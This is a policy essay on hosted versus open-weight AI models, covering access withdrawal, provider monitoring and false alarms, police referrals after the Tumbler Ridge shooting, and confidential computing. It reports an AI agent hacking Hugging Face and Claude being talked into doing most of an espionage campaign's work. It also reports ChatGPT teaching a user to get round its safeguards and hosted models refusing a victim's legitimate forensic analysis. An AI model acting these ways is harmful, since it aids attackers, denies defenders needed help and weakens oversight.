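A developer that can withdraw a dangerous model can also be forced to withdraw a useful one. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that to be sure of complying, the company had to disable both models for everyone. It describes Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

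The government lifted the restrictions at the end of June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to DW, officials had also asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A lawyer whose firm had built its work around Fable 5 would have had to use something else for 19 days, whereas a model on the firm's own computer would have kept running.

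Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available, so most customers could have switched. The episode is more worrying for people outside the United States, whom the order singled out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to assess users' nationality. A provider that assessed nationality would know even more about the people whose conversations it holds.

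Providers can use the same power without any government order. Sokhansanj notes that they may raise prices, change their terms or discontinue a service that people depend on. He adds that their safety restrictions are often too broad and can block legitimate work in education or political organising. AISI, which has no interest in playing down the risks of open weights, sees a benefit in the fact that no provider can change or retire a model once people have a copy.

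Someone who accepts all this could still want the most dangerous models to stay on their developers' servers. The disagreement then becomes who should be able to switch them off and under what rules. Anthropic argued in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

### When the defenders need the model

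In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. The company's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agent had done.

Hugging Face first tried leading hosted models. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials it mentioned had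 to leave the company.

OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Fortune that a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had driven the attack. Keeping weights on the developer's servers is meant to stop outsiders from misusing a model, but it doesn't help if the developer fails to contain the model. In this case, the victim also needed an open-weight model to investigate.

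Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. That is good advice for a company with its own servers, but GLM-5.2 is too large for a laptop, so the lawyer's two-person firm would need to hire someone to run it.

Providers could instead approve defenders in advance and give them a model with fewer restrictions. This would keep the weights protected and might serve large companies well. But a small firm that discovers a break-in may not have applied for approval, and even with approval it would have to send its stolen passwords and client files to a provider.

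Hugging Face's investigators also needed only a model that was good enough and would do the work, not the strongest one in the world. This is a reason to keep capable open models available, but it doesn't much help decide whether a developer should publish one at Astra's level.

### What is a lead of a few months worth?

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If its estimated lag held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, open models would match Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. AISI warns that it can't predict from the measured lag whether open models will repeat the latest jumps in ability, so they could take longer to catch up.

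Defenders with access to the closed model can look for flaws before attackers have anything as good. The software's maker then has to write a patch, and every user has to install it. Finding flaws and writing patches both seem to be going quickly. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, patched more than a thousand in a single month.

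*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks. We would expect this if defenders' head start was helping, though attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools. The article also covers a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Ideas for automated defence are not mature enough to rely on, so defenders may need a head start just to keep up.

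Installing fixes is the slow step. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC has seen in the recent attacks, which used weaknesses that defenders already knew about. More time helps only if someone uses it to fix those weaknesses. A cloud company can update its servers for all its customers in a day, while a hospital may depend on old equipment that nobody can safely update.

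Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaws it fixes, by comparing the old software with the new. If the lawyer's firm installs updates automatically, it benefits from a closed model having found the flaws months before criminals had a model as good. If it puts the updates off until spring, it gets little from that lead and may be easier to attack than before the patches came out.

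## What does monitoring of hosted models catch, and what does it cost users?

A provider that hosts a model can look for misuse, but only by examining every user's messages. Whether the monitoring is worth the loss of privacy depends on how much harm it stops and how often it leads a stranger to read an innocent person's chat.

### How a flag becomes a ban

Monitoring of ChatGPT starts with software, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Classifiers check prompts and answers for misuse, and other tools compare uploaded files with lists of known illegal images. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, so the system can block harmful material immediately.

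Providers also use *cross-session monitoring* to look for misuse across many requests, sessions or accounts. Misuse spread over many requests can escape a check on single exchanges, because each request may look like ordinary work. To connect the requests, the provider needs some record of the earlier ones.

People review what the software flags. Suppose Ruth Kellner, the island vet, asks how much pentobarbital she needs to put down a large dog. The drug can also kill a person, so a classifier might flag the question. Under OpenAI's process, a trained reviewer would then look at the question, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in her behaviour over time. The reviewer could then see her question about lithium and pregnancy, which would make the pentobarbital question look more worrying until they noticed that she was a vet.

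The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for further review. OpenAI limits what reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality, but in its account it doesn't mention telling users like Kellner that someone has read their chats.

If OpenAI bans someone, it may also close their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI investigates a smaller number of cases more deeply, and notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". If a teenager with a linked parental account shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parents without sharing the conversation.

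Anthropic works in a similar way but has published more about hackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that the company finds malicious accounts through automated safeguards and a team of investigators. On its most capable models, it also blocks some requests immediately, such as those for help developing ransomware. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme to keep using Claude for work that both attackers and defenders do.

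### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known detection. In mid-September 2025, the company noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

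The attackers got past Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Claude then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second, far faster than a person could type. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

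Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for hacking and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

The group had already broken into a handful of its targets by the time Anthropic noticed. Anthropic's report doesn't give the date of the first intrusion, so outsiders can't tell how long the attackers went unnoticed. But investigators could use the company's records to trace the operation across its accounts and notify victims. No provider would have had those records if the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers.

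Guru and colleagues later compared this group with other accounts that Anthropic had banned. The group received the highest possible risk score, 100, but had used 30 hacking techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. A monitor that only counted suspicious techniques would therefore not have singled it out. The group differed from those users in how it connected the steps into one automated operation.

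### What other threat reports describe

Both companies regularly publish accounts of the misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) came out in February. The table shows how far some of the operations had got.

| Who | Provider | What they had already done |
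|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Anthropic | Targeted more than 20 organisations and copied over 300,000 national identity records from a North African agency |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Anthropic | Stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company and reached the customers of several others |
| Chinese-speaking hackers, including two undergraduates | Anthropic | Targeted about 50 organisations and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
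| A French-speaking hacktivist | Anthropic | Copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions |
| Romance scammers in Cambodia | OpenAI | Probably defrauded hundreds of people a month |

In all these cases, the provider stepped in after the harm had begun. Monitoring may still have prevented a lot of further harm, but nobody can observe what the attackers would have done next.

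Anthropic also reported stopping research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Early detection matters most in such cases, because a single success could kill many people and a later ban would not help them.

Several of the hackers used other people's accounts. A business connects its software to Claude with an *API key*, a kind of password, and thieves search public code and apps for exposed keys. The hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The thief gets free computing, and the requests appear to come from the key's owner. Checking customers' identities doesn't stop this, and the key's owner may be the first customer to come under suspicion.

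Some of these accounts are easier for outsiders to check than others. The 2025 espionage report contains no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. Anthropic included such traces with several of its 2026 cases. It also noted that Microsoft had separately described the Russian group's method of attacking guests through hotel Wi-Fi.

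OpenAI's evidence on scams comes mainly from what the scammers typed. Some of the Cambodian users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. Their messages suggested that they were taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. In another case, scammers posed as lawyers, including real ones, and offered to recover money for victims of other scammers. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had issued public warnings in that case, so OpenAI isn't the only source of evidence.

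Some misuse is caught through outside tips rather than by scanning chats. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that started with a lead from WhatsApp. A lead lets investigators search for particular people instead of treating every user as a possible suspect, but only if the provider has kept records to search.

Some influence operations had little effect even before the provider stopped them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres and American tariffs. Most of the posts the company found attracted little or no attention. Closing the accounts did no obvious harm, but the case is weak support for reading everyone's chats.

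The largest set of cases comes from Guru and colleagues, who analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They rated 33% of the accounts in the first half of that year as medium risk or higher, and 56% in the second half. They think hackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but say better detection may explain part of the rise. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all the accounts Anthropic banned, let alone for hackers it never found.

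### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous misuse is rare, so even an excellent classifier will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations, and 10 of them are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

- Malicious conversations flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, or about 10.
- Innocent conversations flagged: 9,999,990 × 0.001, or about 10,000.

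Only about one flag in a thousand is correct. The software can't distinguish the correct flags from the false alarms, so people have to read the flagged chats, nearly all of which will be from innocent users. If each flag takes five minutes to review, the 10,000 false alarms will take more than 800 hours, or a week's work for about 21 people.

The result depends on how common the misuse is and how cautious the classifier is. The figures in this table are also invented, and all assume 10 million conversations:

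| Situation | Malicious conversations flagged | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 malicious; catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 malicious; catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.001% | 6 | 100 | 6% |
| 10,000 malicious; catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |

In the second row, the provider sets a higher threshold for flagging chats. Reviewers read 99% fewer innocent chats, but four of the ten dangerous users go undetected. In the third row, misuse is a thousand times more common, as fraud might be relative to terrorism, and half the flags are correct. Monitoring therefore works best against common offences, while the safety case for hosting depends most on rare and catastrophic ones.

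A second classifier could recheck the flags before anyone reads them. If it had the same error rates as the first but made unrelated mistakes, it would cut the 10,000 false alarms to about 10 and lose almost none of the true ones. But both classifiers would probably misjudge many of the same chats. A vet's question about lethal doses looks suspicious if the system has no information about her job. Cross-session monitoring can supply that context, but only by examining more of her conversations.

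If each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users had just one conversation a week, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce a million false alarms weekly. A company is unlikely to have people read them all, so it has to raise the threshold for flagging a conversation or let software dismiss most of the flags, and either way it will miss more real cases.

A false alarm can expose confidential information or interrupt a user's work. If the lawyer pastes in threatening messages that a client received from a former partner, a classifier may flag them, and the reviewer will then read evidence from a confidential case. A mistaken ban could also cut the lawyer off from months of work during an appeal.

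### Studying patterns across many chats

Providers can learn a lot about misuse without having staff read individual chats. Anthropic described an early system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. Clio used Claude to turn a large collection of conversations into a summary of what people were doing:

1. For each conversation, a model extracted a few general facts, such as the topic and the task.
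2. The software grouped conversations with similar descriptions.
3. A model wrote a title and a summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details.
4. The software dropped groups that came from too few people, and a model checked the remaining summaries for private information.

An analyst might then see that many lawyers were asking about ending supply contracts, without seeing the clients or clauses involved. Clio revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules, though no single conversation did, and the company removed the network. Clio also helped staff find mistakes in the ordinary classifiers, which had flagged harmless chats such as Dungeons & Dragons players working out combat.

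Later systems built on the same idea. In 2025 Anthropic described a way to monitor agents that control a computer. One model summarises each interaction and another summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can start with an overview and open only what looks suspicious. The same year, researchers at Google proposed Urania, which uses *differential privacy*, a technique that adds enough random noise that the results barely change whether or not any one person's conversation is included. Clio relied on a model to detect and remove private details, while differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what the results can reveal about one person.

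Aggregate analysis is poor at finding a lone attacker. If a system drops small groups to protect privacy, it will also drop the only person in 10 million who is planning a particular crime. Differential privacy also hides that person by design, because a result that revealed one person's presence would break its guarantee. Aggregate analysis is better suited to finding spam networks and improving classifiers. Someone usually still has to examine the accounts in a suspicious network before banning them.

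The provider's computers still process every conversation in the analysis. Clio protected users from curious staff, but the stored chats remained, and a thief might steal them or a court might demand them.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, a woman killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that she had used ChatGPT and that OpenAI had already banned her once.

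OpenAI's vice president for global policy, O'Leary (2026), described the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025, an automated system detected the woman's account and sent it for human review. OpenAI banned her for breaking its rules but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. After the police released her name, the company discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for recognising banned users had missed.

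The classifier and the reviewers found a dangerous person about eight months before the attack. But she got back onto ChatGPT after being banned, and nobody who could have visited her home knew about the flag.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun changing its rules for police referrals some months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The new criteria are more flexible because someone planning violence may not tell ChatGPT the target, method and time. They would have led OpenAI to report the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police, get better at finding banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use for violence.

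OpenAI has also changed the wording of its public policy. In 2025, as Al-Sibai reported in the online magazine Futurism, the company wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, it wrote that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm. The new version reads more like a commitment, although OpenAI still has wide discretion over what counts as "credible".

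Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026. The province alleges that in 2025 OpenAI's own review team recommended telling the police and management refused, and it argues that one telephone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI called the shooting an unspeakable tragedy and said it remained committed to working with governments and police.

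If the allegation about the review team is true, better classifiers would not have solved the problem, because the people reading the chats had already recognised the danger. The effect of a call to the police is harder to judge. They would have had to decide what to do about someone who had not yet attacked anyone, and much could have changed over eight months. A visit might have led to treatment or the removal of weapons, or it might have made no difference.

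The model's own behaviour may have been a separate failure, which a stricter policy on calling the police would not fix. According to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), an American journalist revealed some of the attacker's chats, and ChatGPT had taught the attacker how to get around its own safeguards.

### When should a provider call the police?

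OpenAI routinely reports the child abuse material it finds. Its *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. The centre passes these reports, which may include information about the user, to the police. The number of offenders is smaller, because OpenAI may submit several reports about one person. The page gives no figure for how many people OpenAI has reported to the police over threats of violence.

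Threats are harder to judge than known illegal images, which software can check against a list, because no list can separate a real plan from a novel, a joke or a fit of anger. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues for a law requiring providers to report serious threats, but acknowledges OpenAI's concern that police may turn up at the homes of people who have broken no law. A startled person may react badly, and the visit itself may end in serious harm. The article proposes expert screening to reduce this risk, but accepts that a reporting law might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat isn't clearly imminent.

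Expert screening would help, but dangerous people are so rare that false alarms would remain a problem. If reviewers dismissed 99% of the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example, they would still send the police to 100 innocent people along with the ten dangerous ones.

The Canadian law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against lowering the threshold. He accepts that a report would have been better than a ban in this case, but only in hindsight. In his view, a duty to report would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and the same reasoning could extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He would instead require providers to publish their criteria for calling the police and how many times they call. If the criteria proved too strict, the government could develop common standards.

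In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab, another Canadian law professor, objects to giving companies a duty without telling them how to carry it out. He wants experts in mental health and policing to help design the rules for detecting harm. He also suggests that Tumbler Ridge may reveal more about failures in mental health care than about failures in AI regulation.

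Canada's government has so far moved closer to Geist's position. Its proposed Digital Safety Act, Bill C-34, would make companies disclose any criteria they use for notifying the police, how often they do so and in what circumstances. As Geist (2026) notes, the bill would not require them to report threats, but a review after five years would consider whether to add that duty. Department of Justice Canada's legal assessment, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable searches among the rights involved. A duty to report would probably make that issue more serious, since the state would then be requiring companies to pass on private conversations.

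Publishing the criteria and the totals would reduce users' privacy very little, and it would show the public whether OpenAI refers ten people a year to the police under its new policy or ten thousand. Reporting how many referrals were mistaken would be even more useful, though companies would need the police to tell them.

The hardest cases involve people who are in distress but not dangerous. If they believe that an angry or despairing message could bring the police, some will stop writing such messages. The provider would then miss the warning signs it was looking for and lose the chance to direct these people to help. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify if they may need support. For many people in distress, this seems better than involving the police, since they choose in advance who will find out.

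### Misuse that never reaches the record

Nearly everything the public knows about AI misuse comes from the companies that sell the models. They choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picks the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. The companies also have an interest in looking vigilant, though that doesn't make their accounts false. Readers can't tell from a long list of bans what share of misuse the companies catch, because the companies can't count the misuse they never noticed.

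Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models in the period its September report covers, and it credits their safeguards with greatly reducing the help hackers can get from them. That is a reasonable explanation, but Fable 5 was available for only part of that time, and hackers may have preferred cheaper models or hidden their activity better. The report doesn't include enough evidence to distinguish between these possibilities.

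People can also go elsewhere when a provider refuses to help them. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The reports described a much larger effort, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that used AI models running on its own computers. OpenAI learned about those local models only because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.

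Some groups keep using hosted models despite the monitoring. Those that posted about data centres and tariffs used ChatGPT even though Chinese open-weight models were available, and OpenAI could not determine why. Hosted models may have been better or more convenient, but either reason will weaken as local models improve.

When people move to local models, the provider no longer has records of their conversations. If many ordinary users leave for privacy, misuse may make up a larger share of the remaining conversations even if the total amount hasn't changed. If criminals leave faster, detections will fall and monitoring will look more successful than it is. The Tumbler Ridge attacker used a hosted service, so OpenAI was able to flag her messages, have someone review them and decide whether to report them. If she had typed the same words into a model on her own computer, no provider would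 have received them, so no referral policy could have applied.

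## How can a cloud service prove what it does with a prompt?

OpenAI can review a suspicious chat because its staff can open it. A verifiable cloud service is designed to prevent anyone at the company from opening a chat, and to let the user's device check this before sending anything. The check is hard to design because the device has only the server's messages to go on, and a dishonest operator could program the server to send any message. Apple, Google and Meta all start by having the hardware report which software it is running, in a form that the operator can't fake without breaking the hardware.

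### From sealed memory to a deleted prompt

On an ordinary server, an administrator with enough access can read the memory of every program, including a model working on the lawyer's termination clause. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or enclave, is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys it never gives to the server's operating system, so someone who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. The processor also switches off the debugging tools that would let an engineer watch the program run. Large models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), so the enclave has to include those too. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode in which the GPU and the main processor encrypt the data they send each other.

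Sealed memory wouldn't help the lawyer if the program inside it forwarded every prompt to the provider. So the processor also *measures* the software by computing a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes how this works for some of WhatsApp's AI features. An AMD processor takes a fingerprint of the firmware and the core of the operating system as they load. That core contains the correct fingerprint for the rest of the operating system and checks the files against it. The operating system then checks the application. If someone alters a file at any level, either a check fails or the processor's fingerprint changes.

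The processor signs the result with its private key. AMD's chips derive this key from a secret fused into each chip and from the version numbers of its firmware, so a chip with outdated firmware can't pass for an updated one. Certificates from AMD show that the key belongs to a genuine AMD processor. WhatsApp includes AMD's master public key, so the user's phone can check the signature without asking Meta.

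The phone also sends a random number, which the signed statement must repeat. Otherwise an attacker could replay an old statement from a server that had since changed. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the service lacked this safeguard before the firm's audit. Meta has since added it.

Finally, the statement has to identify the enclave's encryption key. The enclave creates a new pair of keys, keeps the private one, and puts a fingerprint of the public one into the statement before the processor signs it. Without the fingerprint, a dishonest operator could show the phone a real enclave's statement, then give it the operator's own public key and read the message.

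The phone now has a reliable fingerprint of the software, but the fingerprint doesn't show whether that software keeps prompts private. So the phone checks that the fingerprint appears in a *transparency log*, a public list of approved software. The provider can add entries to the log but can't secretly remove them. It could still approve a version that copies prompts, but it would have to list that version publicly, because phones refuse to connect to unlisted software. Entries for WhatsApp's software also expire, with those for the operating system lasting a few weeks, and Meta publishes a new list of withdrawn versions every three hours. These measures prevent a server from going back to an old version with known flaws.

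If any of these checks fails, the phone doesn't send the lawyer's question. If they all pass, the phone encrypts the question with the enclave's public key. The provider's other machines pass the message along but can't read it. The enclave decrypts the question, runs the model, encrypts the answer, and then discards both the question and the answer.

All this establishes which program is running, but that program could still mishandle prompts, by accident or by design. Someone has to examine it, and the provider has to design the rest of the service so that nothing else needs examining.

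### Apple's five requirements

Apple set five requirements for Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024, and each rules out a way in which the lawyer's question could escape.

The first, *stateless computation*, means that a server uses a prompt only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards. This rules out stored chat histories, abuse logs like the ones OpenAI keeps for 30 days, and training on prompts. Each Apple server also encrypts its data storage with a random key that it never saves and replaces at every restart, so if a faulty program writes a prompt there, the prompt becomes unreadable after the next restart.

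*Enforceable guarantees* means that privacy can't depend on equipment that Apple is unable to lock down. Large websites often decrypt traffic at a load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers, but PCC's load balancers never receive the decryption keys. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine, and nobody can add code while it is running.

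Apple left remote logins out of PCC, even for emergencies, to meet its requirement of *no privileged runtime access*. Engineers see only measurements and error reports whose contents Apple specified and reviewed in advance. These limits probably make some faults harder to diagnose.

*Non-targetability* deals with an attacker who has taken over part of the system. Suppose the attacker secretly controls one server in a thousand and wants the lawyer's question to go there. The question travels through another company's relay with a blind-signed token, the same methods that could hide Ruth Kellner's identity from a chatbot provider. A load balancer picks a small group of servers without knowing whose question it is, and the lawyer's device encrypts the question so that only that group can read it. If each group had ten servers, the attacker could read about 1% of all questions but couldn't choose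 whose. To be sure of getting the lawyer's, the attacker would have to take over most of the system, which Apple would be much more likely to notice.

The last requirement, *verifiable transparency*, lets outsiders check the other four. Apple publishes the software that runs on its production servers, along with some of the source code. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for examining this software and rewards for people who find flaws. An outside auditor has also examined Apple's controls over how it sets up PCC servers, for the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026).

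Apple may wait up to 90 days after listing a version in the log before it publishes the software, so a harmful version could handle prompts for almost three months before outsiders could examine it. The log entry would remain as evidence, but the lawyer's question would already have been exposed.

The same requirements prevent Apple from doing most of the monitoring that OpenAI and Anthropic do, because Apple cannot read a flagged question or link it to the same person's other questions.

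### Running Apple's software in Google's data centres

Until June 2026, Apple designed PCC's chips, wrote its software and ran it in its own data centres. Apple now sends the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and work by agents, to NVIDIA GPUs in data centres owned by Google, one of the world's largest advertising companies. The models for these tasks build on the technology behind Google's Gemini.

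Apple kept the five requirements but had to meet them with other companies' hardware. The main processors come from Intel and use its TEE, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The GPUs run in NVIDIA's confidential mode, and Google's Titan chip helps check that each machine starts with the right firmware. Apple still controls the PCC software, and its devices reject any version it hasn't approved.

A signed statement from a genuine Intel chip doesn't show where the chip is. An attacker could buy the same model and take it apart in a laboratory, or tamper with a server before it reached Google. Apple therefore keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. The ledger, like the software log, is append-only, so nobody can secretly add a machine and later erase the record.

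Apple also requires at least two *roots of trust* from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. A root of trust is the built-in key or chip that all the other checks depend on. If every check depended on Intel's key, one leak at Intel would let a thief forge statements for any software. With a second root from another company, the thief would also have to defeat that company's check.

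Most users of TEEs treat everything outside the enclave as hostile and don't ask what it is. Apple also publishes the software that runs outside the enclave, because a program on the same machine might learn something about the enclave by watching how it behaves. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, explain that Google and Apple developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect it.

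InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* quotes a systems architect, Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what happens if a government makes a demand of Google that Apple would have fought. If the design works, Google can hand over only encrypted messages. To read them, the government would have to make Apple approve different software, which would appear in the public log. The government could still order this and forbid Apple to explain the new entry, but spying on one person would mean changing a service that millions of people use.

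Apple said in June that PCC on Google's machines would gain its full protections gradually during a summer preview, so people who used it early may have had weaker protection than the full design provides.

### What can outsiders inspect?

Google and Meta run similar services for their own products. The first uses of Google's Private AI Compute include suggestions on Pixel 10 phones and summaries of recordings, according to TechInformed. WhatsApp's Private Processing can summarise unread messages and suggest wording. All three companies use enclaves or something similar, hide users' internet addresses behind outside relays, and promise to discard the data. They differ more in how much of this an outsider can check.

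| | Apple | Google | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Apple's own chips, or NVIDIA GPUs at Google | Google's own AI chips | NVIDIA GPUs |
| What the user's device checks | The server's fingerprint is in Apple's public log | The server has a key that Google issues after its own internal checks | The server's fingerprint has a log entry signed by Cloudflare |
| What outsiders can examine | All production software, within 90 days, and some source code | Published fingerprints; auditors also saw programs and source code | Programs, for eligible researchers; the models and their standing instructions stay private |

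The entries for Google come from *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), which Google published when it launched the service. Google compares each server with reference values that it keeps internally, and gives the server a secret key if it passes. The user's phone then checks that the server has the key. This protects the user from a hacker who installs altered software on one server, but much less from Google, because Google decides what counts as passing. A researcher could tell from the published fingerprints that the software had changed, but not what it does. Google planned for later releases to let outside experts inspect the evidence behind these checks.

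WhatsApp's log has the advantage of being kept by another company, Cloudflare. But Meta notes that the log isn't a *Merkle tree*, a structure that combines all the entries into a single fingerprint. A Merkle tree would let anyone who had saved an earlier fingerprint detect a change to an old entry. Because WhatsApp's log is simpler, users have to rely more on Cloudflare to keep the record honestly.

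The log also contains fingerprints of the models and standing instructions that Meta keeps private, so Meta can't secretly give one user a different version. But researchers still can't read the instructions to check whether they would make the model slant its summaries. In its audit of WhatsApp's service, NCC Group (2025) concluded that full transparency would require every file to be open source and covered by attestation. One of its 21 findings was that the server's host could have attached extra network connections to the enclave and used them to send data out. NCC Group found that flaw because Meta gave it access, which is a good argument for giving more outsiders access.

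Apple's service is the easiest of the three to check without the company's cooperation. The lawyer couldn't use any of the three to ask Claude or GPT-6 a question, because each company built its service for its own models and apps.

### What does the protection cost?

Recent measurements suggest that enclaves slow AI very little when engineers set them up well, so speed is probably not a good reason for providers to avoid them.

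The GPU does arithmetic at nearly the same speed in confidential mode, and the delay comes from encrypting what passes between chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that the main processor took 3.5 microseconds to send a single instruction to an NVIDIA B200 in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode. They then simulated a model generating text, which required about 181 instructions per step. When the software sent the instructions one at a time, confidential mode increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When it bundled them, the time rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds.

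Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode reduced the output of well-configured systems by about 1% to 3%, but could reduce it by 30% to 40% on systems running standard software. A provider that needs 100 ordinary servers would therefore need about 103 confidential ones if they were well configured, and up to 167 with standard software. Training a model on eight GPUs was 10% to 13% slower in confidential mode, because training involves much more traffic between GPUs.

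Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low numbers, but other researchers have reached similar results:

- Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's older H100.
- Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports less than 1% extra delay for a model with 32 billion parameters and long prompts.
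- *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the cost on an H200 was high for short prompts handled a few at a time, and fell as the prompts got longer and more numerous.

A busy service handles many requests together, so it should be near the lower end of the overhead range. It may still need spare capacity, since *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that in confidential mode a larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

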